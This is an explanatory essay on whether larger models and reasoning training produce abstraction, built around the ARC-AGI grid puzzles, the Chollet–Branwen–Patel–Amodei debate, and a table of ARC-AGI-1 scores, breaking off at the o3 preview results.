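# The scaling case on abstraction: whether larger models and reasoning training produce the ability to solve new problems

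## The puzzles, the claim and its three parts

In AI research, abstraction means finding a general rule in a few examples and applying it to a new one. For years large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did badly at it on the best-known test, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the test, reported scores of 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 87.5% for a preview of the company's o3 in December 2024. The scaling case is one explanation of that rise. Its defenders hold that abstraction comes from larger models and from training on reasoning problems, and that language models were never missing a separate mental faculty for it. Critics reply that the models still lack something, or that the rise has other causes.

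### The puzzles

The puzzles are the work of François Chollet, at the time a researcher at Google. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, introduced them as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC; the longer name is a later one. A task consists of a few pairs of grids, each with an input and an output, and one more input grid that has no output yet. A single unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver has to work out the rule and build the missing grid. Here is a task simpler than most real ones, with digits for colours and 0 for the black background:

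```
   Example 1            Example 2              Test
input    output      input    output      input    output
3 0 0    0 0 3       0 0 5    5 0 0       4 0 0    ? ? ?
3 3 0    0 3 3       0 0 5    5 0 0       0 4 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0       2 0 0    0 0 2       4 1 0    ? ? ?
```

The rule is to mirror each grid from left to right, so the answer has the rows 0 0 4, 0 4 0 and 0 1 4. Most people see this at a glance and don't notice how many other rules they have rejected. In the first example, the three-cell shape faces the other way in the output, which excludes "slide everything to the right edge". The shape also stays in the top two rows, which excludes a 180-degree rotation.

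Real tasks are bigger and odder. Chollet's grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with a median size of about 9×10, and use up to ten colours. A task has 3.3 example pairs on average. The rule may be to find the shape that occurs most often, to remove scattered noise, or to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The solver must also decide how large the output grid should be. One wrong cell makes an answer wrong, but solvers get three attempts under Chollet's original rules and two in current practice. The tasks require no language or facts about the world. Chollet limited the background knowledge to what he considers close to innate in people: objects, contact between them, small numbers, elementary geometry, and the idea of acting towards a goal.

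The examples in an ARC task never fully determine the answer. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses a real 3×3 task in which each row has one gray cell, and the position of that cell sets the colour of the whole row in the output. One published program that generates further examples of this task keeps to 3×3 grids. Another allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to the region that contains the gray cell. Both rules fit the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to arrive at the one for wider grids. Success on ARC therefore means picking the generalization that the task's human author had in mind, and a solver gets no credit for a different one that also fits the examples.

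Chollet published 800 of the tasks, and anyone can train a model on those. For commercial models, the score that counts comes from a separate set of 100 unpublished tasks, called the semi-private set. It dates from mid-2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second generation of puzzles. The set is only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the tasks to a company's servers to test its model. ARC Prize requires the company to retain nothing, but concedes that some leakage over time is possible.

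### What the model receives

A person looks at a picture. A language model normally gets the same task as one line of text:

```
Input: [[3,0,0],[3,3,0],[0,0,0]] Output: [[0,0,3],[0,3,3],[0,0,0]] Input: [[0,0,5],[0,0,5],[2,0,0]] Output: [[5,0,0],[5,0,0],[0,0,2]] Input: [[4,0,0],[0,4,0],[4,1,0]] Output:
```

Researchers call this conversion serialization. The model processes the line as a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text that may be a single digit or bracket. Mirroring is still easy in this form, since the solver only has to reverse the numbers inside each inner bracket. Vertical patterns are harder to detect, because two cells that touch vertically in the picture are three numbers apart in this line, and would be thirty apart for a grid thirty cells wide. In the blog post *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas puts the distance at up to 60 tokens. Wang,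 Huang and colleagues (2025) print one ARC task in both forms in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* and point out that the line of digits is far harder for people to read than the picture.

This format is still in use. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) gives models the grids as bracketed rows and counts an answer as right only if its dimensions and every cell match. In ARC Prize's official tests of the first two generations of puzzles, the model receives the task and returns a grid. By default, it cannot run code or search the web.

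### How a model comes by its abilities

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token. A model with only this training is called a base model. Scaling originally meant pretraining with more weights, more text and the extra computation both require.

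After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but it can still learn a task from examples in its prompt. This is called in-context learning. A plain ARC test measures this ability, since the example pairs are in the prompt and the weights don't change. Chollet thought the fixed weights were a fatal limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* quotes him as saying that such models are "basically frozen at inference time", meaning when they answer.

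However, a model can write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In the mirror task, it might write that each row is reversed, check this against the second example, and then fill in the test grid. Each line it writes becomes part of its input for the next, so it can check an early guess and drop it if it is wrong.

Reasoning training builds on this. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming. A program marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the chains of thought that led to right answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, and in its plain form it doesn't require examples of good chains.

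Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. A longer chain of thought uses more of it, and so does making a hundred attempts and keeping the best. In an early case on ARC, Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write many small Python programs for each task, refine them, and submit the outputs of the most promising ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set with a simple prompt and 43% with Greenblatt's method.

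ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists models such as GPT-4.5 under "Base LLMs" because they answer in a single shot without extended reasoning. But these are finished chat products that received a good deal of training after pretraining, so they are not base models in the stricter sense required for training experiments.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Chollet built ARC on the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence. Crystallized intelligence is the use of knowledge and practised skill, such as reciting the multiplication table. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to solve a new kind of problem without much help from specific earlier learning, such as a mirror puzzle seen for the first time. Chollet wanted ARC to measure only fluid intelligence, in line with his view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. Each task is therefore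 unique, and most were made by hand, so practice on one was supposed to give little help with the next.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A model with crystallized understanding has learned a general principle during training and can apply it to suitable problems. A model with fluid understanding would be able to identify a principle that is new to it and apply it immediately. The paper finds that models are typically weaker at fluid understanding, but adds that their crystallized understanding is still real.

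The line between practised skill and fluid intelligence is less sharp than the terms suggest. A person who has done five hundred grid puzzles has picked up habits such as looking for symmetry, counting the objects and testing a guess on every example. Those habits are practised skill, yet they also help with puzzles the person has never seen. Much of the scaling case rests on the idea that fluid intelligence may consist largely of such habits, and that a model can acquire them through training.

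### Three claims

The scaling case sounds like one proposition. It is three, and each can be true while the others are false.

1. *No separate faculty.* Solving unfamiliar problems draws on the same learned abilities as everything else a language model does, and it improves as they improve.
2. *The handicap explanation.* Models failed the early puzzles because of how they perceived them or how the puzzles reached them as text, and not because they could not find the rule.
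3. *The training claim.* Reasoning training gives a model the skill to adapt to problems it has not met before.

Evidence against the no-faculty claim would be what psychologists call a dissociation, where one ability improves and another does not. If models kept improving at mathematics and programming but started near zero on every new kind of puzzle, and improved only with practice on that kind, it would be reasonable to conclude that they lacked a separate faculty. A subtler warning sign would be right answers without a usable rule behind them. Beger and colleagues tested for this by asking five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since overtaken), to use the rule of each ARC task in five further ways: write it as a program, judge whether given pairs obey it, invent a new pair, repair a broken pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. On public ARC-AGI-1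 tasks, the share of tasks on which a model managed all five was 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary score. On 50 new tasks that the team made by hand, the share was between 1% and 8%.

Those drops look worse than they are. A model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time, and Beger and colleagues report such a baseline for that reason. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort, and their human check showed only that a team member could produce the ordinary answer. It is harder to explain by arithmetic why models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a working program. This finding counts against the no-faculty claim, and also against the training claim, because a skill that works in only one direction is a limited form of adaptation.

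Mondorf and colleagues instead made the ordinary test stricter by using ten test grids for every rule. They tested only models with freely downloadable weights. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. A solver that had found the rule should rarely make that many mistakes. However, errors in copying out a grid would produce the same pattern, so the handicap explanation could also account for these results.

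That explanation has the clearest tests of the three. It is wrong if models still fail when the grids are described in words or given a more readable layout. It would also be evidence against it if models fail on the puzzles whose rules people find hard, regardless of grid size, or if they describe the grid correctly in their written reasoning and then infer the wrong rule. The idea goes back at least to *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, which found that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 very simple tasks presented as text and attributed part of the difficulty to the sequential encoding. The explanation covers two different problems, though, and fixing one may not fix the other. The post by anokas is about models that read digits, while Wang and colleagues study models that take in pictures.

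A newer, related argument concerns memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a low score on the third generation of puzzles, which are interactive games, to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. Even where the handicap is real, it may not excuse the model. As anokas asks, is it a defect of the benchmark or of the model? A system meant to be general might fairly be expected to cope with a long list of digits.

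Three findings would count against the training claim. A base model might reach the same answers given enough attempts, which would mean that training made an existing skill more reliable but did not add a new one. The gains might be limited to the kinds of problem the model trained on. Or they might be smaller for models that had not practiced on ARC puzzles. The effect of training is also usually hard to separate from that of test-time compute, because a model with reasoning training writes far more before it answers. Greenblatt's 43% with GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, suggests that test-time compute alone could have produced some of the improvement.

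The handicap explanation and the training claim offer competing explanations for the same gain in score. If early models could already find the rules but lost their way in large grids, then part of the jump to 87.5% comes from better grid-reading rather than new skill at adapting. anokas concludes that o3 was the first model able to handle grids of the size that most ARC tasks have, so ARC may overstate o3's gain and understate the reasoning of earlier models. Anyone who makes both claims needs to explain how much of the jump each accounts for.

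The people who make these claims also don't form one school. Some assert all three. Wang and colleagues assert only the handicap explanation, and they conclude from it that ARC scores should be read cautiously as a measure of reasoning. That doesn't commit them to any view about reinforcement learning. In December 2024, ARC Prize held that earlier language models lacked fluid intelligence, so a bad format could not have been hiding it, and that o3 could recombine what it knew into a new solution while answering. This position is close to the training claim without the handicap explanation. ARC Prize acknowledged that its account of how o3 did this was speculation.

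### Two meanings of "scale"

Much of the dispute depends on whether "scale" is used narrowly, to mean model size and training data, or broadly, to mean any added computation, including reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

ARC Prize used the narrow sense of scale when it concluded from o3 that training a bigger version of the same architecture on more data is not enough, and that further progress depends on new ideas. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses the broad sense. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay by Notes from the Circus that is critical of him, quotes him as saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used "to train and run it". If so, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, such as ten. So o3 can count as evidence against scale in ARC Prize's sense and for it in Altman's, even if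 the two agree on every measurement.

It is easy to miss when an argument moves from one sense of "scaling" to the other. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that the benchmark exposes gaps that do not close by themselves through "scaling up" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not say which sense he meant. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that larger models trained on generic text often show only shallow pattern matching, and that mid-sized models trained with specialised data and reinforcement learning frequently match or beat them. Readers who understand scaling in the narrow sense will take this as a refutation of it, while those who understand it in the broad sense will take it as a report on where computation is best spent.

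The scaling case, as its defenders now put it, needs the broad sense of scale because reasoning training is half of the case. But nearly every improvement in these systems uses more computation somewhere, and if all of them count as support for scaling, the claim is very hard to refute. It is easier to test if it specifies the ingredient: size, data, reasoning training or test-time compute. Even then, some results are hard to classify. Greenblatt left GPT-4o's weights unchanged and used more computation on each puzzle, which is scale in the broad sense, but he also supplied a procedure he had designed and a Python interpreter to run the results. We can't tell from the 43% how much each of these contributed.

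## The theoretical argument for and against a separate faculty

The argument against a separate faculty is that if predicting enough varied text already pushes a network towards general procedures, the network needs no separate faculty to solve new problems. Chollet argues instead that such training produces a very large memory, and that intelligence is different from memory. Both sides had stated their case before o3 took the test, so we can fairly ask what each theory implied at the time.

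### From prediction to general procedures

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen set out the positive argument for scaling at length. He wanted to explain why GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

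Branwen argues that people write with logic, causes and physical objects in mind, and that these leave traces in the text, so a model has to pick them up to predict the text well enough. He measures progress in bits per character, which show how uncertain the model is about the next character. One bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A program with no information about English needs 8 bits, because it treats 256 possible characters as equally likely. Once it has learned how common each letter is, it needs about 5. Learning to spell brings the figure down to 3 or 4, and at about 2 its sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. Branwen offers the intermediate figures only as illustrations, but it matters to his argument that early gains are large and easy while later ones are tiny. Learning that Janelle in a story is "she" and not "he" improves a model's average by less than 0.02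 bits per character. He concludes that most of what people call understanding comes with the last fraction of a bit of improvement.

Branwen argues that memorizing takes less space than learning a general procedure only when there are few cases to cover. He guesses that a network can store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space a general procedure for addition would take up. That is enough for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, but there are a million pairs below 1,000 and ten billion below 100,000. The table of sums keeps growing while the procedure stays the same size, so at some point the procedure predicts better and takes less space. Branwen expects the switch from memorizing to the procedure to be fairly abrupt.

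The argument depends most on its next step. Internet text is full of small tasks that differ slightly from one another, such as a quiz, a list of translations, or a column of figures with a pattern in it. Learning each one separately takes too much of a model's capacity, and a general method for working out the current task from the text so far takes less. That method is in-context learning, and if Branwen is right about it, a language model is already learning new tasks whenever it follows examples in a prompt. On this view, ability comes in degrees. A small network trained on uniform data only memorizes, a larger one with more varied data learns to add, and an even larger one learns how to pick up procedures it hasn't seen before.

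Branwen's best evidence for the role of variety comes from experiments with a video game called CoinRun. Agents trained on hundreds of levels mastered those levels but got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

However, the argument shows only that a general procedure would be useful, not that training will find one. Branwen admits that for this reason it struck him as a magic trick for years. He lists what could have gone wrong: the method might need more text than exists, a model might go on absorbing facts forever, or abstraction might require a different architecture. He thought GPT-3 had settled these doubts, but that was generous, because by his own rough estimate it still had about twice a person's error at predicting text. He estimated that closing the gap the same way would take some two million times as much computation.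 He also suggested that something like ARC might capture the flexibility that standard language tests missed. People tried GPT-3 on the public ARC tasks that year, and Chollet says it scored zero.

Branwen's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), gives a reason why pretraining might be slow to produce abstraction even if the argument is sound. Facts constantly help to predict text, whereas correct reasoning rarely decides the next token, so a model will memorize an enormous number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile. This helps explain why reasoning training could matter so much, since its whole reward depends on a correct deduction that may be worth only a tiny fraction of a bit in pretraining. Proponents of scaling can use this point, but they then concede that size and text alone were a poor route to the skill.

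### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet could accept the story about addition and still deny the conclusion, because he means something else by intelligence. He sees it as efficiency at acquiring skills, and his 2019 paper turns that view into a mathematical definition. The definition measures the skill a system reaches over a range of tasks, with more weight on tasks that are further from anything it has met. It then compares that skill with the knowledge built into the system and the experience it has had since. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less built-in knowledge or less experience is more intelligent by this definition.

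If two programs each solve 80 of 100 new puzzles, one after practising on fifty and the other after practising on ten million, they would tie on a leaderboard, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Chollet thinks developers can use enough data or built-in knowledge to give a program skill without general ability. He uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with some more general ability, and we are right to infer intelligence. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because the general ability belonged to its programmers.

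Chollet applied the idea to language models in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (June 2024), an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a model in training memorizes a huge stock of small programs, or templates for solving problems. Given a new question, it fetches the template that fits and applies it to the new values. For example, a model needs only the template for fractions of a group to work out what fraction of a class is twelve years old, though doing so looks like reasoning. It can't build a new program out of pieces of old ones, or does so very poorly. Chollet calls this program synthesis, and he considers it real reasoning. Because each ARC task requires a new program, he expected models to fail at them even though the programs are short.

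Chollet gave the example of a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. He said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine. A solver that had the general procedure would work equally well for any shift. This is a good test of his theory because anyone can repeat it on each new model, and a model that handles every shift would no longer support his point.

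He attributes the limit to the nature of neural networks. He argues that training fits a smooth curve to the data, and that such a curve generalizes only to cases near that data. He proposes a hybrid in which a search through possible programs does the reasoning and a neural network guides the search. He told Patel that memory and intelligence are "separate components" and that the field has built only memory.

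### Patel's objections

Patel argued the other side, though partly as devil's advocate. His objections were better than the explanations he had heard from believers in language models. When he asked them why the models did badly on ARC, he found their answers "somewhat contrived".

Chollet contrasts models, which need masses of data, with humans, who adapt at once. Patel objects that children drill algebra for years before they learn calculus. He argues that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has merely memorized algebra, so we shouldn't say it of a model. Chollet agrees that reasoning needs a store of knowledge to build on, and that most of what people learn in school is memorization, but he holds that people, unlike models, can also go beyond it.

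Patel's best example was a language with fewer than 200 living speakers. Google's Gemini 1.5 model could translate into it after being given a grammar and a dictionary in the prompt, although Patel said the language was not in the training data. This looks like the quick learning that Chollet thinks is missing. Chollet replied that he would assume the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data, but he offered no evidence for that. His reply shows a weakness in his account, because if he takes success or failure as proof of whether a template was there, no result can count against him.

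ARC was supposed to prevent this, since its tasks are new by design. When Patel asked what it would mean if a model reached 80% within a year, Chollet said the field would quite possibly be on track for artificial general intelligence, provided nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test set. Six months later, o3 scored 87.5%. ARC Prize credited it with recombining knowledge while answering, which makes it a different kind of system from the earlier models, so its score doesn't contradict Chollet's account of them.

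Patel and Chollet also debated interpolation, which means filling in the cases between known ones. Chollet had called language models interpolative memories. Patel asked why creativity couldn't be interpolation in a higher dimension, since scientists also combine existing ideas and a bigger model can learn a more complex surface to interpolate on. He cited grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples, for instance in arithmetic, and much later switches to a rule that works on new ones. Chollet called that memorization plus pressure towards shorter descriptions. Patel asked whether this wasn't just generalization, and Chollet agreed that it leads there. He also agreed that a network with limited capacity will store reusable pieces that serve many skills. This brings both of them close to Branwen's argument about addition. They disagree only about how far the process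 can go, with Patel expecting it to reach fluid intelligence and Chollet expecting it to stop at local generalization.

*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (2024), a sceptical commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Patel does little more than repeat that enough interpolation is the same thing as intelligence, which assumes the answer. The wording is the commentary's, not Patel's, but the complaint is partly fair. In grokking, a network finds one rule for one kind of problem after very long training, whereas an ARC task requires a new rule from about three examples. Patel gave no argument that models must progress from the first ability to the second. Chollet gave little argument that progress must stop, apart from his claim about curves and the low ARC scores of the day. The commentary itself finds it very odd that a model could translate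 an obscure language from a grammar book and yet fail at simple puzzles.

Patel also passed on a forecast from friends who expected general AI within a few years. They agreed that scaling wasn't enough and that models also needed deliberate reasoning, but they thought this would be fairly simple to add through reinforcement learning that favours reasoning traces ending in correct answers. Chollet considered it the hard and unobvious part. The friends were right about the engineering, since they had described reasoning training quite exactly and companies got it to work well within their time frame. Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a model are needed to tell whether the result is what Chollet meant by intelligence or only more practised skill.

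### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, extended the argument to reinforcement learning in February 2026. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that he still holds a hypothesis he dates to 2017 and calls the "Big Blob of Compute". The hypothesis is that clever new methods matter very little and a short list of ingredients matters a lot. He listed seven from memory. The first four are the amount of computation, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or earning a reward. The last two help keep very large training runs numerically stable.

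The broad scaling claim is that more computation, more data and a wider range of tasks produce the ability to solve new problems. It would be wrong if all three kept growing while that ability stalled until somebody invented a new method.

Breadth of training matters most for abstraction. Amodei recalls that GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's series, learned from a narrow set of literary texts and didn't generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 began to generalize after training on a far wider sample, the pages that Reddit users had linked to. He remembers giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data, though it had never seen that exact problem. He thinks reinforcement learning is now changing in the same way. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to programming and are now adding many other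 tasks. With enough variety, he says, the model should generalize to tasks outside the training set, so the aim is not to cover every skill, just as nobody tried to show GPT-2 every possible sentence.

One weakness of the analogy is that GPT-2 got its variety from text that millions of people had already written. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with some way of judging the result, and companies have to build many of these one at a time. The range of such tasks may never come close to that of the web. Amodei is a little unsure about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a basic scientific discovery, but says that Anthropic already sees skills carry over from checkable tasks to others. He also says that performance rises steadily with the logarithm of training time across many tasks. He gave no figures for either claim, and Patel noted that nobody has published a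 scaling law for reinforcement learning like the one for pretraining. Amodei also runs a company whose plans depend on his being right about this.

Patel put a harder objection to Amodei, taken from the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. It holds that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need custom-built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet, so if companies have to build them, perhaps they are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei conceded that there is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and no person encounters trillions of words. He answered that a model starts from random weights, while a human brain starts with structure that evolution gave it. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a lifetime of learning, and in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning.

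This is a reasonable reply to Sutton, but it does less against Chollet, whose definition adjusts for built-in knowledge as well as experience. Counting pretraining as one rather than the other doesn't make a model more efficient by that definition. The efficiency we measure does depend heavily on what we count. A model that solves an ARC task from three pairs of grids is as efficient as a person if we count only the examples in the prompt, but it is one of the least efficient learners ever built if we count everything it read beforehand. Chollet told Patel that bigger models learn from fewer examples because they have more building blocks to reuse. Most people would call that a gain in the ability to learn, but it may not be one by his definition, since the building blocks must be counted too.

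### Degrees and faculties

Much of the scaling argument rests on the claim that learning ability is a matter of degree. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made this claim most directly in August 2025, in reply to the post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025). The post had suggested that examples in a prompt may only help a model recall ideas from training, not teach it new ones. The commenter answered that "sample efficient learning", meaning learning from few examples, is not something models either have or lack. Models are worse than the most capable people at learning new things, the commenter wrote, but they are improving, and it would be hard to find a task on which they aren't. The post's author agreed that there was no sharp line, but replied that the field might still be heading for a fairly low peak. The author added, while admitting that this was an intuition, that some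 of the improvements could be like climbing a ladder to get closer to the moon.

The claim that the ability to solve new problems comes in degrees refutes only a crude version of the separate-faculty idea, in which people have the faculty and models have none of it. Any real success by a model on a new problem is enough to refute that version. Chollet doesn't hold it, and in the 2024 interview he said that language models have some degree of generalization, that human thought is always a mixture of pattern matching and reasoning, and that the two lie on a spectrum. He also placed two rival ways of solving ARC on a single spectrum. One adjusts a language model's weights for each puzzle, which he sees as a shallow recombination of millions of pieces. The other searches through programs, which he sees as a deep recombination of one or two hundred. He defines intelligence itself as an efficiency,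 which is a matter of degree.

A faculty can be separate and still come in degrees, as Cattell's fluid and crystallized intelligence do, so pointing to a spectrum doesn't settle the dispute. The telling evidence would be models in which one of the two improved without the other. Chollet told Patel that scaling up a model's stock of patterns makes it more skilful without raising its intelligence "one bit", and that GPT-4 had more skill than its predecessors but the same degree of generalization. Patel disagreed, holding that bigger models reach higher levels of generalization.

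A dissociation of this kind is hard to measure, though. To know whether a problem is new to a model, you have to know what it trained on, and the training data is enormous and mostly secret. Patel remarked that it's hard even to tell whether a given example falls within it. So neither defenders nor critics of scaling can prove whether a success involved a new idea. Whether ARC scores rise abruptly or smoothly is also no evidence for or against a newly acquired faculty, because Branwen's theory allows for sudden jumps when a general procedure overtakes memorized answers.

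Another objection to the scaling case doesn't depend on a separate faculty. Ability might come in degrees, as the image of the ladder suggests, and rise with scale, but still level off too early. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the most notable person to have moved towards this view. Branwen counted him among the few true believers in scaling and quoted him from 2019 on the amazing things that enough computation and data would do. In November 2025, Sutskever said that further scaling alone would not transform what models can do. His warning is serious because he helped to build the scaling case, but it is a judgement about future returns. It is consistent with Chollet's diagnosis, and equally with the view that the right training tasks, or some better way of learning, are still missing. It weakens the scaling case as a forecast more than as an explanation of what has already happened.

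The table shows what each theory predicts, though some entries are inferences from the theories and not forecasts that anyone made. Both sides partly stated their positions on changed formats. Branwen blamed some of GPT-3's mistakes on how text was fed to it, and noted that adding commas to long numbers improved its addition. Chollet told Patel that ARC grids are small and easy to flatten into a sequence, and that models trained on a task could handle slight variations of it, so reading the grid wasn't the problem. The entry on reasoning training is the weakest test of the four, because Chollet would also expect success if the training amounts to adding a search over programs.

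| Change | If abstraction grows out of general training | If abstraction is a separate faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Larger base models | Scores on new puzzles rise with size, possibly in jumps | Familiar tasks improve; scores on new puzzles stay low |
| Reasoning training | Gains carry over to unpractised puzzles, more so as the training tasks become more varied | Gains stay close to the practised kinds of problem, unless the training adds a real search for new programs |
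| Changed formats | A more readable layout can raise scores a good deal, because some of the ability was already there | A more readable layout helps little, because the model still can't find the rule |
| New puzzle types | Stronger general models start higher, without practice on that type | Every model starts near zero and improves mainly through practice on that type |

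## The ARC-AGI-1 score record: what size did and what reasoning training did

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 let us check two of these predictions, about larger base models and about reasoning training. ARC Prize ran most of the tests. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports early results, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) covers the version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released, and a running list called *Results* has recent scores. In the table, a chat model answers without extended reasoning, and a reasoning model has had reasoning training. From GPT-4o onwards, all scores are on the 100 tasks in the semi-private set.

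| Date | Model | Kind | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Base model | 0% | Public tasks |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Chat | 2% | Not stated |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Chat | 5% | Simple prompt, 0.3 minutes per task |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 14% | Same prompt, 0.3 minutes per task |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | Reasoning | 18% | Same prompt, 4.2 minutes per task |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | Reasoning | 20.5%, 31%, 35% | Low, medium and high effort |
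| Dec 2024 | o3 preview | Reasoning, with practice on ARC | 75.7% | 6 samples per task |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview | Reasoning, with practice on ARC | 87.5% | 1,024 samples per task |
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 15.8% | About 6,000 tokens per task |
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Chat | 10.3% | Single answer without extended reasoning |
| April 2025 | o3 as released | Reasoning | 41%, 53% | Low and medium effort |
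| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning | 97.5% | Same score at high and maximum effort |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 | Reasoning | 98.5% | Best listed score |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Reasoning | 98.5% | Best listed score |

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, compiled a shorter version of this series that became well known in December 2024. The Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI's o3* reprinted it. The scores run from 0% for GPT-2 and GPT-3 through 2%, 5%, 21%, 32% and about 50% to 76% and 87%, but they don't all come from the same test. The 5% for GPT-4o is its score on the semi-private tasks, while the 21% for o1-preview matches its score on the public tasks, where GPT-4o got 9%.

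The starting point of 5% also makes the rise in 2024 look larger than it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another chat model of that year, scored 14% with the same simple prompt. According to ARC Prize, Jeremy Berman had already reached 53.6% on the semi-private set before o3, using a system built around an existing language model. The o3 preview's cheaper run scored 22 points higher than that, which is still a large gain but much smaller than the usual comparison with 5% suggests.

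### The effect of size

Size alone did very little. GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2, yet Knoop lists both at zero. Scores rose by five points over the next four years, up to GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its later models, so outsiders can't plot score against size. But it introduced GPT-4.5 as its largest chat model yet, and ARC Prize (2025) reports that it scored 10.3%, less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored the year before. Even the gain over GPT-4o could be luck, since it amounts to about five tasks in a hundred.

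Chollet compares these scores with those of brute-force search, in which a computer tries one small program after another without any learning. Such methods had solved up to half of the tasks years earlier. Chat models still scored far lower even when scaled up, and he takes this as proof that they could not adapt to anything new.

The ARC-AGI-1 scores count against the narrow scaling claim that more weights and text are enough. The handicap explanation is only a partial defence, since trouble with large grids would not have stopped the larger models from doing much better on small ones.

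Later scores suggest that a very large model isn't necessary either. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% in August 2026, the same as the o3 preview's best run. It has 27 billion weights, less than a sixth as many as GPT-3. Size may still have helped indirectly, because companies often train small models on text generated by larger ones. A recent model can still score poorly, as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did in October 2026 with 22.7%.

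### Reasoning training before o3

The first reasoning models were only a modest improvement. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 13 points but Claude 3.5 Sonnet by just four. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, it scored 21.2% to Claude's 21%. It took fourteen times as long per task.

ARC Prize was puzzled that o1 did so well in mathematics and programming contests but only modestly on grid puzzles. A separate-faculty theory predicts this kind of gap. ARC Prize attributed it to training that had moved models from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning. On this account, models could reuse familiar patterns of argument and would do well wherever those patterns applied, but would still struggle to construct a new line of reasoning.

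The full o1's score depended heavily on the length of its chain of thought. In its analysis of DeepSeek's R1, ARC Prize reports that o1 scored 20.5% with about 7,000 tokens per task, 31% with 13,000 and 35% with 22,000. Only the effort setting changed, so the 14.5-point gain came from test-time compute. R1 wrote about as much as o1 did at low effort and scored 15.8%, barely more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning training therefore seems to have helped mainly when the model was allowed to write a lot. The training may still have been important, because a model without it might have had little use for 22,000 tokens.

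### The o3 preview test

In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview of o3. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran it in two settings, one with 6 samples (complete attempts) per task and one with 1,024. ARC Prize did not explain how OpenAI turned 1,024 attempts into the answers it submitted; a common method is to take the most frequent answer.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
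| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
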